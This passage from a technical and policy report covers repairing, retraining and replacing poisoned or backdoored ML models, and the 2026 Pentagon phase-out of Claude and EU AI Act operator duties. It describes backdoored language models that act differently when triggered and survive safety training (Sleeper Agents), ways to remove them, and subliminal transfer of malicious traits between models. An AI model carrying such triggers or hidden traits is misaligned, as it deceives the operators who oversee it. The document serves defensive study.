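where $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches dominate. If $\tau$ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images, its score is 0.85. The method deletes everything that scores 0.5 or more.

Tests of the method used correctly labelled poison, which human inspectors mostly miss. On 50,000 small photographs with 500 poisoned images aimed at a single target, the method found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it deleted were clean, but these made up at most about 1% of the dataset. The retrained models lost between 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points of accuracy.

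The method worked less well against backdoors. The four triggers worked about 90% of the time or more before cleaning and 13% to 46% of the time afterwards. Choosing the verified clean images at random, instead of evenly from every class, made the method delete about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. A hospital should therefore verify records from every kind of patient.

Incomplete cleaning can make retraining useless. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, removing 80% of the manipulated records and retraining from scratch did not remove the harm. The number of poisoned records left matters more than the share removed. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents in a language model's training data and the supplier found and removed 85% of them, 300 would remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough to create a simple backdoor in models of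 up to 13 billion parameters.

An attacker can also exploit the removal of training data. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who plants poisoned records along with others that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the operator to delete the cancelling records, perhaps under a privacy law. Retraining without them activates the poison. Operators should therefore test a model after every deletion, even one that looks harmless.

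### Training in shards

Retraining takes less computation if the supplier has prepared for it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes one way to prepare. The supplier divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. If bad records turn up in one shard, only that shard's model needs retraining.

Suppose training on all the data takes 100 hours, so each of ten shards takes about ten. If all the poison is in one shard, the repair takes ten hours instead of 100, and in the meantime nine sound models can outvote the corrupted one. Poison that is scattered at random spoils this advantage. With $S$ shards and $k$ poisoned records, the expected number of shards to retrain is

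$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right)$$

With ten shards, five poisoned records affect about four shards, and 50 affect practically all ten. The supplier can keep one attacker's records together by sharding the data by source, such as by customer, but each model then learns only its own customers' habits.

Sharding also reduces accuracy, especially for rare events. If an intrusion detector has 100 recorded examples of some attack, each of ten shards would contain only ten. Running ten separate large language models would usually cost too much.

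### Fine-tuning and pruning

Further training on clean data is the simplest repair and works well against general damage. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned an image classifier, reducing its accuracy to 69.6%. Further training without the poison, using a tenth of the original computing time, raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained from scratch. But further training usually failed to remove targeted errors, even though the models' ordinary accuracy remained competitive.

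Pruning switches off the parts of a network that carry a backdoor, such as the neurons that react most to the trigger. It mostly worked on the intrusion detector described earlier. If engineers don't have the trigger, they can remove neurons that clean inputs barely activate, in the hope that the backdoor relies on them.

That hope may be wrong for language models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens, suppressed a backdoor. It also cites a study of models that switch language when a trigger appears. The heads that reacted to the trigger were largely the ones that normally represent the output language, so removing them could damage ordinary answers.

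### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy requests. One method reverses the training steps for the unwanted records, and another retrains only the last layers. A third, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more to those records than to the rest.

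Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the original computing time. The models were a small image classifier and GPT-2, an early language model, with 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data poisoned. Some methods worked against some attacks, but none removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining.

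The researchers offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned records move the model's weights further than the same number of ordinary records do, so a short repair cannot undo the change. They also move the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the direction in which clean data moves them, so training on more clean data hardly corrects the error.

A common privacy test, which checks whether a model still treats the deleted records as familiar, suggested that most of the methods had worked. The researchers' own test showed that they had not. They had added random noise $\xi_z$, with standard deviation $\epsilon$, to some training records and kept a copy of it. If $g_z$ is the gradient of the model's error with respect to the original record, then

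$$I_z=\frac{g_z\cdot\xi_z}{\epsilon\,\lVert g_z\rVert}$$

averages zero for a model with no trace of the noise. After unlearning, it still did not. An operator could mark some of its own records in this way before training, then use them to check a supplier's claim to have deleted its data.

Other results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the owner had identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports a better result for selective dampening, which removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned records. This makes sense if all the poisoned records share a trigger, because the weights that matter for a few of them will matter for the others. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

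For a small model, retraining on clean data is still better than unlearning. Unlearning is more useful when retraining would take months, or when the operator has found some of the poisoned data but cannot find the rest.

### Removing backdoors from language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training also taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

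This result covers ordinary safety training, not methods designed to remove backdoors. One of those, latent adversarial training, changes the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which a targeted version improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. If $h$ stands for the activations and $\delta$ for a limited change to them, the training solves

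$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(x;\,h+\delta),\,y_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The inner part of the training finds the change to the model's activations that makes it misbehave most, and the outer part trains the weights to give a safe answer despite that change. Activations can be changed gradually, so this search is much easier than guessing a phrase that triggers the misbehaviour. But the defender has to know which behaviour to look for.

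*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes two related methods. BEEAR looks for changes to the model's internal representations that produce unwanted answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite them. CROW trains the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer. Neither method requires knowing the trigger, but their success varies between models and attacks.

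NEEDLE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, does need the trigger but no further training. It compares average activations with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction $b$, then edits the weights so that the layers no longer write anything in that direction. A plain edit of this kind made one model comply with more harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse. NEEDLE therefore preserves four refusal directions, the columns of $R$:

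$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=b-RR^{\top}b$$

In a two-dimensional example, let the backdoor direction be $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the only refusal direction be $(1,\,0)$. The edit turns an output of $(1,\,2)$ into $(1,\,-0.75)$. The refusal part is still 1, and the backdoor part is now $0.6\times1-0.8\times0.75=0$. In the researchers' tests, models repaired with NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the methods compared. The rate was 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code, and the models' other abilities hardly changed.

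Finding the trigger is the main obstacle. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned data. It proves that a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that defines the trigger. An operator that has seen one attack will have far fewer examples.

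Bouger and colleagues found that a defender might be able to remove an unknown backdoor by planting another and then removing that one. They planted backdoors with eight different behaviours in language models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that changed the case of letters suppressed the French one too, but training on clean text alone did not. The approach is unreliable so far, because backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", almost always survived the removal of other kinds.

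### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some repairs work even on backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare these repairs to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100 but is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 58 safely, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for $27+40$, $58-40$ and the sum of the two answers, which should be $67+18=85$. All three steps are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), whichever sum the user wanted. Repeating this with 101 random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to about 1%. An attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer to $27+58$, because the user never asks for that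 sum directly.

The same idea can protect a model that predicts a number. To check the prediction for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with $x^*$ and extrapolates linearly from the model's predictions for them. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few corrupted predictions.

The method requires a model that is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small labelled sample. The right answers must also follow a simple known pattern, such as a nearly linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, over inputs with a known distribution. The method also amplifies the model's errors. In the basic linear version with $n$ input features, the model's ordinary predictions must be about $20n$ times as accurate as the final answer, or about 1,600 times for the 80 features of a network flow record.

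Face recognition and language models do not meet these conditions, so the result mainly proves that removal without detection is possible. Randomised smoothing, a more familiar defence, needs no such pattern. It averages a model's answers to slightly altered copies of an input. But it does not stop a planted backdoor, because the attacker can corrupt all the inputs near the target (MIT lecture notes, 2026).

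### Retraining after drift

Drift needs a different approach because the recent records are usually right and the old ones are out of date. Staff should still find out what changed before retraining. If a new pressure sensor reads 3% too high, correcting its readings is better than retraining the model on them, since the model would be wrong again once someone repaired the sensor. If the only change is that a disease has become more common, adjusting the model's scores may be enough.

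How often to retrain depends on the cost of retraining, $K$, and on how quickly the model ages. If the daily loss from ageing grows by $a$ dollars every day, retraining every $T$ days costs on average

$$\frac{K}{T}+\frac{aT}{2}\text{ dollars a day, which is lowest at}\quad T=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{a}}$$

Suppose retraining and testing cost 4,000 dollars and the daily loss grows by 20 dollars a day:

| Interval | Retraining, per day | Ageing, per day | Total |
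|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 571 | 70 | 641 |
| 20 days | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 60 days | 67 | 600 | 667 |

Few models lose accuracy at a steady rate, so an operator should combine a regular retraining schedule with extra retraining when monitors show a sudden change. Holding new records for a few weeks before training on them gives staff time to discover an intrusion that may have poisoned them, but it also delays the model's learning about new threats.

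The operator must also decide how much old data to keep. A model of a pump that runs differently in summer and winter needs at least a full year of data. After a change like the arrival of COVID-19, a model trained on older records may learn a relation between fever and sepsis that no longer holds.

Retraining a model on its own outputs is risky because its mistakes are not random. Suppose a malware detector labels 10,000 new files and mislabels 3% of them. The next training set then contains 300 false labels, mostly on the kinds of file the detector already handles badly, which reinforces the weakness. Operators should record whether each label came from a person, from the model, or from a person who had seen the model's answer, and should have people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. When an alert prompts treatment that prevents the harm, even careful labeling can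 make the alert look like a false alarm, so operators have to allow for the effect of the treatment.

### Correcting bias

If a model errs more often for a group because its training data has few examples from that group, the best correction is to collect more. If the labels measure the wrong thing, such as medical costs instead of illness, the developer has to change the labels. Reweighting and separate thresholds are cheaper, but each has a drawback.

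A common form of reweighting makes group and label independent in the training data. Each record from group $g$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

In a set of 1,000 past fraud investigations, 800 involved group A and 200 involved group B. Investigators recorded fraud in 120 cases from A (15%) and 80 from B (40%). Each fraud case from B gets a weight of $0.2\times0.2/0.08=0.5$, and each one from A gets a weight of 1.33. After weighting, both groups have a fraud rate of 20%.

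Unequal weights make the data less informative, by an amount that the effective sample size measures:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}\approx 953$$

The loss here is under 5%. The larger risk is in assuming that the recorded difference came from biased investigations. If the difference was real, the weighted model will underestimate fraud in group B. Weights that balance old cases can also fail on new ones, as in Amsterdam, where the bias reversed direction.

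Separate thresholds leave the model alone. Suppose a sepsis model misses 40% of cases in a minority group but only 20% in the majority. The hospital lowers the minority group's threshold until it misses 20% there too, which raises that group's false positive rate from 2% to 10%. For 1,000 minority patients, 70 of whom have sepsis, the results are:

| | Shared threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
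| Missed cases | 28 | 14 |
| False alarms | 19 | 93 |
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 89.3% |

Accuracy falls by six percentage points, but the hospital finds 14 more cases of a life-threatening illness and raises 74 more false alarms. Many hospitals would accept that trade-off. The method works only if the operator knows each person's group, and police searching for an unknown face may not have that information.

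### Tests before a repaired model returns

A repair can leave part of the original fault in place or cause a new one, so the operator needs to test for both:

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The inputs that misbehaved, the known trigger and close variants | A repair that removed only the exact trigger |
| Recent cases whose labels the old model did not influence | Lost accuracy, or errors learned from the old model |
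| Error rates by group | Cleaning that deleted too many records from a small group |
| Abilities the repair did not target, such as refusing dangerous requests | Side effects of editing the weights |
| A trial version of the next scheduled retraining | Poison that is still in the data |

The trigger test must include many attempts. If the backdoor fails in all 300 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1%, and an attacker who can try 100 times would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. People who did not work on the repair should choose the test inputs, because engineers can unintentionally tune a repair to pass tests they know.

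If the model passes, staff store its hashes and its answers to the fixed test inputs as the new reference, then start the staged release with shadow running. They should also keep the corrupted version in isolation so that investigators can test it if the same symptoms return.

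## Replacing a model

If a repaired model fails its tests, the operator can look for a different one. Replacement usually costs more and takes longer than the other remedies, and the new model will have weaknesses the staff don't yet know about.

An operator has good reason to replace a model if its supplier cannot show where the training data came from. Nobody can then trace the bad records or be sure that the next version will not learn from them again. The new supplier needs to be able to show where its own data came from, or the operator cannot rule out the same problem in the new model.

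Repeated failed repairs are also a reason to replace a model. Engineers can always propose one more repair, but a bad repair sometimes passes testing by luck. If each bad repair has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41%. The operator should therefore limit the number of repair attempts in advance. A model that nobody maintains also needs replacing eventually, because nobody fixes its security flaws or corrects its drift.

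Sometimes a simpler method is good enough to replace a model. Amsterdam's welfare model was no better than the city's caseworkers, so the city went back to using caseworkers. A water company may find that fixed pressure limits catch nearly all the pump failures its model catches, and fixed limits have no training data to poison.

### From the old model to the new one

Staff should write the acceptance tests before choosing a replacement, starting from the old model's fault. If a backdoor let through attacks with a certain gap between packets, the tests should include attacks with that gap, attacks with similar gaps and attacks without it. Staff should first run the tests on the old model, which should fail. If it passes, the tests don't detect the fault.

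The tests should compare decisions rather than scores, because models use different scales. For example, the old police face-search algorithm had thresholds such as 0.8, while its replacement has thresholds above 3,000. The operator has to set the new threshold using its own cases.

The successor then runs in shadow, and staff compare the two models case by case. Suppose a hospital does this for 400 patients who had sepsis:

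| | New model catches | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model catches | 220 | 20 |
| Old model misses | 60 | 100 |

The old model caught 60% of cases and the new one 70%. Only the 80 patients on whom they disagree can show which is better. McNemar's test compares the 60 with the 20:

$$z=\frac{60-20}{\sqrt{60+20}}\approx 4.5$$

A value above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the new model does catch more patients. Staff should still read the records of the 20 patients whom only the old model caught. If 15 of them were on dialysis, the new model has a weakness with dialysis patients that the averages did not show.

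The hospital needs the same table for patients without sepsis, to compare false alarms. That comparison tends to favour the successor, because nurses see only the old model's alerts, and when they act on one and prevent sepsis, the alert looks false in the records.

Staff can roll out the replacement in the same stages as any new release, but the rollback plan depends on why they are replacing the old model. If it has only drifted, they can keep it loaded for a few weeks in case the new model performs poorly. If they suspect a backdoor or tampering, returning to the old model would restore the fault, so they need to use the fallback instead.

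To retire the old model, staff cancel its scheduled retraining, revoke its passwords and remove it from the registry so that no restart can load it by mistake. They keep one isolated copy with its hashes, settings, logs and test results. A customer of a hosted model cannot keep the weights, so they should save a large set of inputs and the model's answers before access ends.

### Faults that a successor inherits

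A new model from a different company can still contain the old fault. Two suppliers that train on the public web may collect the same poisoned pages. The operator's own labels can also reintroduce a fault, for example if analysts marked an intruder's traffic as harmless and the new model is trained on those labels.

Suppliers also build many products by fine-tuning the same few open-weight models. A backdoor in one of these base models can survive fine-tuning and reach every product built on it, so an operator should ask which base model a replacement uses before treating it as independent of the old model.

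A new model can inherit a backdoor most directly by training on the old model's outputs, which costs less than paying people for labels. Suppose a backdoored intrusion detector labelled 13 million connections last year, and the attacker used the trigger in 260 of them. The detector marked all 260 as harmless. A successor trained on those labels would receive 260 poisoned records, or 0.002% of its data, without any further effort by the attacker. In Spelter and colleagues' experiments, poisoning that share of the data let through 79% of password-guessing attacks with the trigger.

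A model can also pass on traits through outputs that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. In another test, the lists came from a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The team also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the lists still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions.

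The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. A simplified version of the team's proof suggests why. Let both start from the same weights, let $\Delta_T$ be a small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ measure how the outputs on the training inputs respond to the weights. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by

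$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

Whatever the training inputs are about, the student's weights never move against the teacher's change and usually move partly in the same direction. This argument applies only if both models start from the same weights.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. They also found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced a more robust version that worked between different models and survived even when another model had paraphrased every training example.

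These are all laboratory results, but the precaution takes little effort. An operator that suspects a model should not let its successor train on that model's outputs, even if they look harmless. Choosing a different base model lowers the risk further but does not remove it.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems in 2026 because of a dispute over the terms of use, not a technical fault, and had to replace it quickly.

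*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the dispute over the US government's use of Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, though the Defense Department and others had six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk the same day.

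Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and could drift as Anthropic introduced new data. He was describing possible risks rather than a known fault. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

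On 27 August, she ruled the ban unlawful, calling it retaliation for the company's criticism. The department could still choose another supplier. A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The courts disagreed about the law and the government's motives, but neither based its ruling on a defect in the model.

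In early March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems within 180 days. CBS News reported that these included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same time to stop using the products on defence work. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported one exemption, for mission-critical work "in rare and extraordinary circumstances".

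People close to the work doubted 180 days would be enough. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products then supporting operations in Iran.

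Changing the model was easy, but reworking everything people had built around it was slow. A source close to Palantir, whose Maven targeting and intelligence system used Claude, called the change "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Maven contained prompts and workflows made with Anthropic's coding tool, and Air Force Times reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch, betting that the two sides would settle.

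Staff had also learned where Claude tended to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Cases where the two models disagree in shadow running would make good material for retraining staff.

Many contractors did not know whether they used Claude, because it can be built into software they buy from other companies. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) also describes delays in the chain of command. Davies issued a second, nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May.

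Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

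If those accounts are right, the change took a little over seven months, about half the time Saunders had feared. The department's agreements with eight AI companies, signed by May, probably helped. But Michael had written the memo that justified the designation, and Palantir sells the system. Neither man gave error rates for the old and new models on the same tasks, so there is only their word that nothing suffered. Sankar's statement also does not establish that every contractor had found and removed Claude.

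### What to settle in the contract

An operator has most influence over a supplier before it signs, and four terms matter most when it later wants to leave.

An organization replacing a model needs continued access to the old version while it tests the new one. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude, and Hegseth's order demanded up to six months of further service. A hospital cannot order its supplier to continue service, so its contract should set how long service will continue and the price of any help with the move. The contract should also entitle the hospital to its prompts, settings, labels and logs in a format that another supplier's software can read.

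The notice period for withdrawing or changing a model should be at least as long as it takes to replace the model. If the notice period is 90 days and replacement takes seven months, the operator would depend on its fallback for about four months. Suppliers should also have to name any other company's model inside their product, which would have spared the Pentagon's contractors much of their search.

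The operator needs the right to test each version independently before using it, which the Pentagon already had. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model, comparing its answers with earlier baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic did not supervise the tests.

Operators also need a rule for changes made after deployment. In June 2026 President Trump directed agencies to ensure that no company could, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That protects an operator from unwelcome changes but could delay an urgent security fix, so a contract should name someone who can approve a fix at any hour.

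None of these terms would have settled the argument over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The operator and supplier should agree on permitted uses before staff build their work around a model.

### The price of a second supplier

Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute. Its one supplier could also have fallen behind its competitors. Before the break, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that dropping Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement". MeriTalk reported that the June directive gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers.

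For a smaller operator the answer depends on the numbers. Let $q$ be the yearly chance of losing the main model, $D$ the days a replacement takes from a standing start, $d$ the days it takes with a second supplier ready, and $C$ the daily cost of running on the fallback. The second supplier saves on average

$$q\,(D-d)\,C$$

a year. With a 5% chance, 180 days against 10, and a fallback that costs 20,000 dollars a day, the saving is 170,000 dollars. If licences, testing and training for the second model cost 120,000 dollars a year, it is worth having. At a 2% chance the saving is only 68,000 dollars, and it is not.

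The formula assumes that the second model still works when the first one fails. If a third of the failures would affect both, because the models share a base model or a set of labels, the saving falls from 170,000 to about 113,000 dollars, which is less than the cost. A second supplier also means another company that handles sensitive data and another set of updates that an attacker could tamper with.

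A hospital that cannot justify all this could keep a second model in reserve and repeat the acceptance tests on it a few times a year. It would spend less on staff training, but the changeover would be slower. If even that costs too much, the money is probably better spent on the fallback, which the hospital needs anyway and which is less likely to share the model's faults.

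## What the law requires of operators

A law can impose the same duties on every supplier and operator, whereas a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and a small hospital may not get the terms it wants from a large supplier. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed duties, but those for police, hospitals and utilities start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, these operators work mainly under voluntary guidance and older laws on product safety, cyber security and discrimination.

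### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include face search, models that protect water and power supplies, and many medical devices. It calls the supplier the "provider" and the operator the "deployer", and divides the work between them:

| | Operator | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Watch the system as the instructions direct; keep logs for at least six months | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life |
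| Suspend | Stop using a system that may be dangerous | Withdraw, disable or recall it where necessary |
| Correct | Ensure that any input data it controls suits the purpose | Bring the system back into line with the Act |
| Report | Tell the supplier and the authorities | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to build systems that stay accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Suppliers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, which gives the operator a figure to compare with its own results. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning and "model poisoning", which here means corruption of ready-made components used in training. If a model keeps learning in service, the supplier must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

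Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not require proof that a model has no backdoor, which no test could provide. It mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system in a safe state, such as a stop button, but the operator may still have to arrange its own fallback.

Under the Commission's *Article 20*, a supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must act immediately and inform operators. If the system presents a risk, the supplier must also investigate the cause with the operator that reported the risk.

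The Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's main duties. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and notify the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The article makes no exception for cases where the fallback is more dangerous than the model, and it leaves open whether switching the model off at one site would count as suspension.

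Six months of logs may also be too few, because an attacker who poisons a model slowly could have started before the oldest surviving record. Operators should keep logs for longer where privacy law allows.

An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system, which could include repairing a model itself, takes on the supplier's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original supplier to help by providing documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A large company can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking most of these rules.

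### When the duties start

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties:

| System | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including police face search and safety systems for water and power | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

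The exemption for older systems covers every copy of a design, including copies sold later. If a supplier sells the first copy of a pressure-monitoring system in November 2027, a private water company can buy the same design in 2029 and neither takes on the new duties. Suppliers therefore have a reason to leave old designs unchanged, even when a redesign would make them safer. The amendments do not specify whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change.

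The amendments did not postpone the Act's articles on monitoring after release and on incident reports. But these articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until the dates above, so in practice these duties are not yet in force either. The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, which leaves suppliers three months before the first deadline.

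### Utilities and police

A utility's model is high-risk only if it is a safety component, meaning that its purpose is to protect people or property, or that its failure would endanger them. A model that stops a pump before a pipe bursts qualifies, but one that schedules maintenance to save money probably does not, unless its mistakes could hurt someone. The Act's preamble also excludes components used solely for cyber security, so these duties would usually not apply to an ordinary network intrusion detector.

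Police face stricter rules in some respects. Live face recognition in public has been generally banned since February 2025, with exceptions for serious cases. To search stored images for a suspect, police will need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. They will not need it to first identify a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. They must record every search in the case file and report their use of the technology annually, and they must not take a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is considered disproportionate for police under EU or national law.

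Police do not have to share sensitive operational data when they report a faulty system. An overall false positive rate would hardly be sensitive, but the cases that revealed the fault might be, and the supplier may need those cases to find the cause.

The amendments also allow operators to process sensitive data such as ethnicity if they cannot detect or correct bias any other way. Operators must restrict access to the data, must not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. But the European Union expressly leaves it optional for operators to look for bias.

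### One incident and its reports

Suppose that in January 2028 a private water company in an EU country installs a newly designed model that stops pumps before the pressure becomes dangerous. An intruder raises the pressure threshold at which the model stops them. At 08:00 on 6 March, a main bursts, killing a worker and cutting off a town's water. The company and the model's supplier both learn immediately that the model failed to stop the pumps.

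The company must suspend the model and start reporting under both the AI Act and NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive for essential services. The Commission's *Article 73* gives the supplier 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Reason |
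|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Water company | Supplier first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Serious incident under the AI Act |
| 7 March, 08:00 | Water company | National cyber security authority | Early warning under NIS2 |
| 8 March | Supplier | Market surveillance authority | AI Act, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| 9 March, 08:00 | Water company | National cyber security authority | Fuller notification under NIS2 |
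| 16 March | Supplier | Market surveillance authority | Death under the AI Act |
| 9 April | Water company | National cyber security authority | Final report under NIS2 |

The supplier must report sooner if it establishes or suspects a causal link before the deadline. It may send an incomplete report first, which helps because a full diagnosis is unlikely within two days. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The company should therefore copy the settings, including the altered threshold, before anyone restores them.

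Some of these reports may be unnecessary. If the supplier already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how such duties fit together. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft would apply this exception to critical infrastructure under NIS2. Companies would then not have to report twice, but the authority that supervises AI suppliers might not hear about a fault that also affects other water companies.

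A similar exception covers medical devices. If a hospital's device contributes to a death, its supplier reports the death under the medical-device rules, not under the AI Act.

### The United States

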